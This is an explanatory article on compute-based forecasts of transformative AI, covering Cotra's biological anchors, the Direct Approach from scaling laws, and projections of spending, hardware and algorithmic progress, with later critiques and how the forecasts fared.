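| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | Not estimated | 10% |

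The combined distribution is Cotra's version of R, the requirement in the crossing formula. She told Filan that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Cotra set the weights by judgement, starting with the long-horizon anchor, which she regarded as a somewhat conservative default. She gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount of compute or less would be enough, and a 90% chance for the evolution anchor's amount or less. She then divided the 80% among the five anchors that require less compute than the evolution anchor. The medium horizon got the largest share because she thought shortcuts could plausibly reduce a horizon of months or years to hours or days, but were less likely to reduce it to seconds.

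The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even repeating evolution's computation would not produce a transformative model with 2020 methods. For example, training might get stuck on poor solutions, or the brain might be far more powerful than Carlsmith estimated. Cotra did not assign this a higher probability because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see a case for 50%. The anchors provide no estimate of the compute needed in this scenario, so she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it held. This caps her forecast at 90% before 2100.

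Moderate changes to the weights hardly move the median of the distribution. If each anchor is treated as a single point at its own median, the three that require the least compute hold 35% of the probability, and the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The overall median therefore falls on the medium-horizon anchor and stays there unless at least 15 percentage points move to anchors that require less compute, or to those that require more. Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, and the median still falls in the same place. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) likewise reports that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast, because the low-compute and high-compute anchors roughly cancel out.

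Larger disagreements do matter. Cotra could see how somebody might give only a one-in-three chance that the long-horizon anchor, or any anchor requiring less compute, would be enough. The median would then be above 10³⁸ FLOP, more than three orders of magnitude higher. The chance of early transformative AI also depends mostly on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together get 25% of the weight. Open Philanthropy most needed to know this chance because the main practical question, Cotra told Filan, was whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years.

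*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that the economist David Roodman objected to weighting the anchors separately and preferred a single model with two levels of training. The inner level corresponds to an animal's learning during its life or to one training run, and the outer level to evolution or to researchers trying out different designs. The total compute would then be the compute for one run multiplied by the number of designs tried. The post argues against this and interprets Cotra's weights as the chances that the first achievable transformative AI will resemble each anchor. This is a fair defence of averaging the short and long horizons, which are rival guesses about one quantity. It works less well for the lifetime and evolution anchors, because a human brain needed both evolution and a childhood.

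### What horizon length measures

The phrase "time horizon" now has another common meaning, which makes Cotra's anchors easy to misread. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI system's ability by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. An Astral Codex Ten article uses these measurements to judge Cotra's anchors. By early 2026, AI could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and the article concludes that this rules out the short-horizon anchor.

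That conclusion treats two different quantities as one. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback during training, while METR's is the length of the tasks a finished system can do. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and could then do a day's programming would have a horizon of about a second in Cotra's sense and a day in METR's. It would support the short-horizon anchor by showing that skills learned from quick feedback carry over to long tasks. A model that learned the same work from feedback at the end of day-long projects would support a longer horizon. METR's measurements alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

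Even with the right definition, training compute may not rise in proportion to the horizon. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a 2023 post about reinforcement learning experiments, reports that the data requirement was the sum of a part that depended on the task but not on the horizon and a part that grew in proportion to the horizon. If the fixed part is large, lengthening the horizon from one second to a thousand multiplies the data requirement by much less than a thousand. Cotra's formula would then exaggerate the gaps between her three neural-network anchors. The post adds that long tasks often provide few rewards to learn from, which could raise the requirement again.

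The experiments supported other parts of Cotra's method. In reinforcement learning too, compute requirements followed a power law in model size with a similar exponent, and the multiplier could differ greatly between environments. But the experiments did not measure the multiplier for work such as running a research project, which the forecast depends on.

### The scaling exponent after Chinchilla

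Cotra's exponent of 0.8 was out of date within two years. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend proportional scaling, which means an exponent of 1. Changing only the exponent in Cotra's formula would multiply the requirement by (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.2, or almost 800. This greatly overstates the effect, because K would also have to change.

A better comparison uses Chinchilla's own ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. For a network of Chinchilla's size, Cotra's formula gives about 0.8 trillion data points, not far below the 1.4 trillion tokens DeepMind used. For a network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, Cotra's formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points and the Chinchilla ratio gives 6 × 10¹⁵. Using the Chinchilla ratio therefore raises the neural-network anchors by about one order of magnitude, which is far less than the uncertainty about horizon length.

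Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, explains why a more efficient way to train networks could make transformative AI look further off. Her method fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, then estimates how much data a network of that size needs. If the Chinchilla result raises the amount of data, it also raises the compute needed for training. A forecaster who instead fixed the level of performance would draw the opposite conclusion, since Chinchilla's recipe reaches that level with less compute.

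Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* questioned the fixed size. One pointed out that an animal cannot easily live longer or take in information faster to get more data. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger than would be ideal if data were plentiful, so a smaller network trained on more data might match them. Another replied that a larger network learns more from each new example, and that learning quickly is much of what people mean by intelligence. This reply is strong if Cotra was right that a transformative model must learn as efficiently as a person, but the case for a smaller network is better if the model only has to perform well on work similar to its training data.

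A data shortage could also limit training. One commenter cited an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, about 1/2,000 of what the Chinchilla ratio implies for Cotra's network. Developers would have to make up the difference with video, audio, simulated environments and feedback on tasks, and language-model scaling laws may not hold for those kinds of data.

### The review of the evolution anchor

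*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the many objections to the evolution anchor and estimates their effect. The most common objection is that Cotra counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but not the computation needed to simulate the world they lived and competed in.

| Objection | Who made it | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
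| Add the cost of a simulated environment | Nuño Sempere | Still about 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| Base the estimate on the energy Earth received from the Sun | Ege Erdil | 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
| Simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule | The blogger meanderingmoose | 10⁶⁰ FLOP |
| Allow for intelligence having evolved by luck | Ege Erdil | Up to 10⁴⁷ FLOP |
| Evolution is an inefficient way to search | Marius Hobbhahn | Lower; reduce the anchor's weight to 3% |

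The range is enormous partly because the critics are estimating different things. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation evolution took and the computation people would need to produce intelligence by a similar process. The second task probably requires far less detail than a molecular simulation of the Earth. Sempere's addition of between 5 × 10²⁷ and at least 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Cotra also expected environments to take relatively little computation. In a passage quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, she notes that running a video game takes roughly as much computation as running the AI that plays it.

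The argument from luck is harder to dismiss. Any species that asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, even if it evolves on almost no others. Evolving intelligence again might then take many repeats of Earth's history, and Erdil allows for up to a million times Cotra's figure.

Ahuja and Schmidt also revised Erdil's energy calculation. He had converted sunlight into computation at the limit set by Landauer's principle, which no organism comes close to. They instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and then that of the whole body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They prefer 2 × 10⁴⁰ as an upper limit. This is a fifth of Cotra's estimate and has the same main weakness, since it still depends on translating biological activity into FLOP, a step they themselves call "abstract and weird".

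These disputes matter little for the forecast because the anchor has a weight of only 10% and lies near the top of the distribution. Moving it to 10⁴⁵ or even 10⁶⁰ FLOP would not change the 80% of the weight below it or the overall median. It would mainly reduce the chance of transformative AI late in the century.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Some of the change came from the supply of compute, including a nearly tenfold upward correction to her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. But her most important reason was a new view of what the first transformative model would have to do.

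In 2020, Ajeya Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their research ten times as fast would cut that to one year. A model that automates a single field can probably be smaller than one that automates every field, and it can learn programming from quick feedback.

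This also weakened the argument for long horizons. Cotra no longer thought the first transformative models had to learn new tasks efficiently, because models that learned slowly could speed up AI research first, and more efficient learners could come later. She had still seen little evidence that meta-learning was starting to take less compute. She would have been impressed by a model that trained on various video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours.

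She therefore gave significant weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N", which assumes that training would take about as much compute as "just scaling up language models to brain-ish sizes". Its horizon is about one second, while the short-horizon anchor has a typical value of 32 seconds, so it requires about 30 times less compute. Developers could still add reinforcement learning afterwards, provided it took much less data than the original training.

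Deep learning had also continued to improve with scale, which made Cotra modestly more confident in the approach, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. She counted the Chinchilla result and the surprisingly slow commercial use of language models as reasons for longer timelines. She described her numbers as volatile and worried that they could be biased either way, by reluctance to move far from her published view or by the influence of her friends and colleagues, most of whom expected transformative AI soon.

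The revision depends on the claim that automating AI research would speed it up many times over. A commenter objected that researchers are often short of compute for experiments rather than short of people. Two of the benchmark results that surprised forecasters combined fairly simple techniques with very large amounts of compute. If experiments are the bottleneck, a model that does the researchers' work might speed up progress only modestly, and the bar for transformative AI would move back towards where Cotra put it in 2020.

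Much of the change in the requirement thus came from a different view of which task is enough, and only a small part from new measurements of how much compute training takes. The brain estimate at the start of the calculation stayed the same.

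## Setting the threshold from scaling laws instead of biology

Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement depends on comparisons with brains and evolution. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) derives its estimate from scaling laws. The method, which Barnett named the Direct Approach, assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if experts cannot tell an AI model's writing from a human expert's, even over a long passage, the model must be able to do the work that the writing records. Alan Turing's imitation game relies on the same idea. Barnett and Besiroglu applied it mainly to science, where the passage might be as long as a research paper.

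### From loss to a judge's verdict

A language model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss equal to the entropy of the text. Any loss above that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, δ, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has a matching form:

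L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the floor, E, as the entropy of text, so δ = A/N^α + B/D^β.

The same δ determines how quickly a judge can identify the author. If an ideal judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly and reads a human-written text one token at a time, each token shifts the judge's log-odds towards the truth by δ on average. The rate for the model's text is nearly the same when the two sets of probabilities are close.

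Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of about 2.2. The judge stops at the right answer nine times in ten, so the log-odds move towards the truth by an average of 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The judge therefore needs about 1.76/δ tokens on average.

People are worse at this than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that each token moves a person's log-odds only 1/*s* as far, where *s* is the "slowdown factor". This gives

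k ≈ 1.76 × s / δ

where k is the model's k-performance, the average number of tokens a judge needs to tell the model from a human expert. They illustrate the idea with a chess program that a grandmaster can identify only after 250 moves. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

### A worked example

Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens and its median estimate of the slowdown factor at 53. With k = 5,600 and *s* rounded to 50, the model needs

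δ = 1.76 × 50 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0157

The next step is to find the cheapest training run that reaches this δ. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, give corrected constants for the law: A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Since training compute is 6ND, a run is cheapest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The two terms then make up 51% and 49% of δ:

- A/N^α = 0.00805, so N ≈ 5.45 × 10¹³ parameters
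- B/D^β = 0.00765, so D ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁴ tokens
- 6ND ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP

By the same constants, Chinchilla has a δ of about 0.157, and the judge would identify it after about 560 tokens. For the judge to need a passage ten times as long, δ must be ten times smaller, which takes about 400,000 times Chinchilla's compute. The required compute grows as k/*s* to the power 1/α + 1/β, which is 5.6 with these constants. The relationship between compute and k-performance is a straight line only on the logarithmic axes of Barnett and Besiroglu's chart, though they describe it as linear.

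Small changes to *k* or *s* therefore have very large effects on the compute requirement. Epoch AI's default 80% range for *k* runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Using the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale, about 21,000 tokens, would raise the requirement in the example to about 4 × 10³² FLOP.

Barnett and Besiroglu criticised Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, but their own is hardly more precise. With the original constants, Epoch AI's default ranges for k and *s* alone imply an 80% interval of about 18 orders of magnitude, before adjusting for the absence of transformative AI from the training runs of the time. The method's advantage is that experiments could narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed one in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. Comparing their speed with the ideal judge's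 would give the slowdown factor. In the meantime, Epoch AI polled its staff, whose answers put the middle 70% of the distribution for *s* between about 10 and 290.

*Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 walk-through by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, tested how these inputs affect the forecast date. It used a version of Epoch AI's calculator that gave a median of 2033. Raising the range for k tenfold moved the median to 2057, and assuming judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had much less effect, because the calculator takes into account that training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

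### Why Barnett and Besiroglu call it an upper bound

Imitating experts well enough to fool a judge may be sufficient for doing their work, but it is not necessary. For example, a program can play superhuman Go in a style that is recognizably not human. Developers may also find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human writing, or AI may transform society by some route other than science.

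For these reasons, Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound". It doubts that the bound is more than a few orders of magnitude too high if deep learning on sequences of tokens remains the main approach. Its calculator lowers the estimates by a factor that was chosen by judgement, not measured. It multiplies each estimate's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, so a bound of 10³² FLOP becomes a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP.

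In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) found the approach elegant and recommended publication, but described its result as a *conditional* forecast of an upper bound. If the conditions fail, the true requirement could exceed the bound.

One condition is that the judge is good enough for the test to prove competence. An ideal judge would still have odds of about 10³⁸ to 1 on who wrote a paper that meets the standard in the worked example, so the paper could contain a great many errors that the human judge overlooks. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for a very strong judge, with special tools and unlimited time, but such a judge would have a low slowdown factor. With *s* = 5 instead of 50, the example's requirement rises to about 10³⁵ FLOP. High slowdown factors bring the forecast forward, but they also make fooling the judge weaker evidence that a model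 can do the work.

Sempere also had doubts about the slowdown factor. Judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it, and real judges probably also misread some evidence as pointing the wrong way. The derivation also assumes that a judge's confidence rises in small steps and stops almost exactly at 90%. That assumption does not fit a model that is nearly always convincing but occasionally makes a revealing mistake, as image generators did with malformed hands.

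### Work that the text does not record

A language model could learn to write a plausible account of an experiment in a scientific paper without being able to run one, and a reader who has only the text may be unable to tell that the experiment never happened. An ideal judge would do better, because real papers report true results more often than invented ones do, but the forecast uses the human judge. Physical work leaves even less of a record in text. Barnett counted the lack of impressive progress in general-purpose robotics as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

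The derivation treats language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that its statistics don't change and can all be learned from a long enough sample. Sempere wondered whether texts containing new discoveries fit this description. A model could closely match the statistics of past papers and still be poor at finding something that none of them contains.

Average loss can also hide weaknesses in particular skills. Most tokens in a paper are routine, and a mistake in the central argument may affect only a few of them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that loss can fall smoothly with scale while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. A low enough δ would rule out serious weaknesses, but the δ in the worked example may not be low enough.

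The constants also come from internet text, and scientific writing may be harder to learn. In Epoch AI's compute-based framework, Barnett suggests adding about two orders of magnitude to allow for this. He cites evidence that scaling-law exponents are similar for different kinds of data, although the multipliers often differ. With this addition, he thought that fewer than about 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, using 2022 algorithms, to match human writing over passages longer than an average scientific paper.

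### Errors in the fit and the distance beyond it

Barnett and Besiroglu used the original constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, which turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the law. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, and that their fitting software had stopped before reaching the best fit. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500.

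Even with the unrounded original constants, the worked example comes to 1.7 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 70 times the corrected figure. When Convergence Analysis put the corrected constants into the code that accompanied the 2023 report, the median requirement also fell, from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. These dates are later than the online calculator's because the code uses different assumptions. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues excluded five outlying data points from their fit. With the constants that Convergence Analysis lists for a fit including those points, the worked example falls further, to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

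The corrections lower the bound without making the extrapolation more reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of up to about 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. Training the largest model on the most tokens would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and the worked example extrapolates to five million times that. It also needs more than 200 times the 3.2 trillion tokens in the estimate of public text cited earlier.

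Even much shorter extrapolations are unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they looked for alternative versions of the law that fitted the data at least as well as the one found by the usual procedure. At 300 times the largest training run, these alternatives differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this spread arose because the usual procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, two versions within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

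The floor, E, poses a more basic problem, because the worked example requires a loss within 0.016 of it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, about twice that gap. E is also the limit for only one family of networks trained in one way. The entropy of text could be lower, for instance because a network can use only a limited amount of earlier text. If the entropy were 0.02 lower than E, the judge in the example would identify even an infinitely large network after about 4,400 tokens, less than the length of a paper. No amount of compute would then be enough, so the method would not give an upper bound.

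### The 2023 forecast and the tournament inputs

Epoch AI combined the requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate a date. In 2023, the model's default settings gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. Epoch AI later revised several inputs and corrected errors in the code, and the last version on its site gives a median of 2029 and an 85% chance by 2050. It presents these figures as the predictions of a model that extends past trends, not as its researchers' overall views. In May 2023, Barnett's own median was 2045, partly because he expected regulation to cause substantial delays.

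*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how much the date depends on those trends continuing. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022 with 89 experts, about a third of them from fields other than AI or existential risk, and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. Some questions covered spending on AI training and progress in algorithms, so Hadshar could put the participants' answers into Epoch AI's calculator.

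| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in algorithms, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Growth in spending a year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' direct estimate of the chance by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

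The forecasters' inputs moved the median 16 to 29 years later. Growth in spending mattered most, followed closely by progress in algorithms. Even with these cautious inputs, the calculator's probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 14 times the superforecasters' own estimate and 4 times the experts'.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. The tournament's survey defined transformative AI as a rise in world output of more than 15% above its previous peak within a year, whereas the calculator only estimates whether enough compute is available to train the AI. Participants gave higher chances, 13% and 25%, that by 2070 there would be cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparably profound effect, but these are still far below 53% and 65%. Hadshar thinks the participants would probably have rejected the calculator's other assumptions. Participants were not asked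 how much compute transformative AI requires, so the comparison cannot show whether they would have disputed the Direct Approach's estimate or expected obstacles other than compute.

The direct estimates are not a reliable standard either. The same experts gave a 16% chance of such growth by 2070 but only 10% by 2100, although the probability cannot be lower for the later date. Both groups have also underestimated AI progress so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which ranged from AI to climate technology, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.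 Epoch AI chose most of its inputs for spending and algorithms in the same way, by extending current trends.

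## Projecting the supply of compute and reading off a date

Cotra and Epoch AI estimate the compute requirement in different ways, but both turn it into a date by projecting the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year. Effective compute is the product of three factors:

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is what a developer pays for the computation in its largest training run, and FLOP per dollar is how much computation each dollar buys. Their product is physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform. Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in computation from better training methods since a base year. If a 2026 method gets the same result as a 2020 method with a tenth of the computation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 counts as 10²⁶ effective FLOP in 2020 terms.

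Cotra estimates the compute required with 2020 methods, so her model counts later algorithmic improvements as increases in supply rather than reductions in the requirement. She forecast the three factors separately, as *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes.

### Cotra's three projections

The starting point is GPT-3, which took about 10^23.5 (3 × 10²³) FLOP to train in 2020. At Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would have cost about $3 million. Cotra projected the factors as follows:

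- Spending on the largest run would jump to $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of US gross domestic product.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years for 50 years and then stop falling.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit.

Cotra's price projection was a compromise between two trends. The computation a dollar buys had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes her reasons for compromising. The slow trend was more recent, but the fast one had lasted much longer and had continued through several changes in hardware. An adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on its predecessor.

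Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown about image recognition. They retrained successive networks until each matched AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. In notes reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, Cotra explains why she assumed slower progress. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure how far an improvement reduced the compute needed for a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She assumed progress of about 30% a year, and warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

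### From a growth rate to a date

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, the time needed to get from a starting supply S₀ to the requirement R is

years = log₁₀(R / S₀) / log₁₀(*g*)

If the requirement is, for example, 10³⁴ FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's distribution, supply has to grow by 10.5 orders of magnitude from its 2020 level of 10^23.5 FLOP. If supply grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude annually and reaches the requirement in about 19 years, in 2039. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it gains 1.03 annually and takes about 10 years, until 2030. The table adds a slower growth rate and the median requirements of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors.

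| Requirement | Growth of 2.4 times a year | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ FLOP | 2040 | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 2048 | 2039 | 2030 |
| 10³⁸ FLOP | 2058 | 2046 | 2034 |

If compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the dates for all the requirements in the table fall within seven years of each other, whereas the choice of growth rate moves the date for 10³⁴ FLOP by up to 18 years.

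Cotra's own median was 2052, often rounded to 2050. It is later than every date in the middle row because she expected growth to slow down. Her assumptions imply roughly these yearly multiples:

| Period | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2025 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 1.4 years |
| 2025 to early 2040s | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 years |
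| After the early 2040s, with 3% economic growth | 1.03 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4 years |

The supply of compute grows by an average factor of 3.6 a year over the 2020s, but it does not reach 10³⁴ FLOP until about 2043. Cotra's median date is later because the middle of her distribution is somewhat above 10³⁴ FLOP and her limit on algorithmic gains slows growth further in the final years.

### Barnett's objection

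The crossing formula, P(t) = Pr[R ≤ S(t)], allows for uncertainty about the requirement R but treats the supply S(t) as known. Barnett objected to this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra gave the requirement a very wide distribution but used a single guess for each supply factor, even though she described these guesses as much more tentative than her work on the requirement. Her final distribution over dates is therefore too narrow. Before 2020, Barnett had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and he argued that a suitably widened forecast would hardly change that view.

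Barnett also thought the forecast should move later. He expected the price of computation to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly, and gave about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. A commenter replied that extra uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones. They also suggested that specialised chips, better networking and lower-precision arithmetic could make AI computation get cheaper faster than computation in general.

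Cotra's price forecast has been closer so far. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips improve by about 30% a year, which halves the price of compute every 2.6 years. Barnett was right that relying on single guesses made the forecast too confident, but the wrong guess was the one about algorithms, and correcting it made the forecast date earlier.

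### How the projections fared

In 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed Cotra's and Davidson's projections together because they were similar. He drew on a 2025 update by John Crox, who had compared Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI.

| Factor | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Rapid growth | Close to the forecast |
| FLOP per dollar | Price halves every 2.5 years | Close to the forecast |
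| Length of training runs | Left out | Added to growth |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times a year | 3.0 times a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year |

The length of a training run appears separately because Alexander defines spending as the money companies put into chips and data centres, and a company can get more FLOP out of the same chips by training for longer.

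The 3.6 in the last row is a forecast of growth in *effective* compute, and it matches Cotra's average for the 2020s. Alexander separately gives 3.6 as the growth in *physical* compute that Epoch AI measured, which he multiplies by 3.0 to get 10.7. Crox puts the rate in Davidson's original model at only about 2.5 times a year, and the measured rate at about 12, so the forecasts may have fallen further short than in Alexander's figures.

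Underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error. Correcting its rate from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year raises the expected growth from 3.6 to 8.3 times a year, which moves the date for 10³⁴ FLOP from 2039 to 2031. Correcting everything else moves it only one more year, to 2030. Cotra would have avoided about three of these nine years of error if she had not slowed down the image-recognition trend. Alexander attributes the underestimate to the task used to measure progress. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that efficiency can appear to improve ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

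Cotra's forecast of physical compute was very accurate, partly by luck. Her assumptions imply that the largest training run of 2025 would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. But in 2022 she cut her estimate of the price of compute nearly tenfold, which implies that a run of that size should have cost far less than the $1 billion she had projected. She had overestimated both the price of compute and the spending, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

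### How long physical compute can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about fourfold growth a year, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the world's stock because it was using only 10–15% of the AI compute in operation.

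That room for growth will run out. In Epoch AI's example, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubles its spending on AI chips and data centres every year. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output, so Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy. Supply was already tight in 2026. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, even though new chips were better value.

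A commenter on Barnett's post described a more distant limit. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, and one that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If this trend and world economic growth both continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year by about 2080. Another commenter replied that each factory's output has risen along with its cost, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady.

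A slowdown in spending growth delays the projected date much more if the compute requirement is high. Suppose effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2029, when it reaches about 10^32.8 FLOP. Spending then stays flat, while chips keep improving 1.3-fold a year and algorithms 3.0-fold. Supply reaches 10^34 FLOP in 2031, a year later than without the slowdown. It reaches 10^38 FLOP in 2038 instead of 2034.

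### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The figure of 3.0 times a year may itself be too low. Ho and colleagues used their capability scale, which covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to relate a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = *k* ln F + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from training with more compute by the same method, and *b* is the quality of the method. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models within each of three Llama families. Meta trained the four models in each family in the same way but with different amounts of compute. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

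The estimate depends heavily on which family *k* comes from. The first two families give rates of four and five, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Their full range is 1 to 50. If they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to nine.

If physical compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithms add a sixfold gain each year, supply reaches 10³⁴ FLOP in 2028. With no gain from algorithms, it reaches that level in 2039. With a fiftyfold annual gain, it would have passed 10³⁴ FLOP before the end of 2024. Transformative AI had not arrived by then, so either the fiftyfold rate or the 10³⁴ FLOP requirement would have to be wrong.

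Information from Anthropic also suggests that algorithms have improved quickly. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most". Growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3 would have produced a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, so many leading models used less than a seventh of what the trend predicts.

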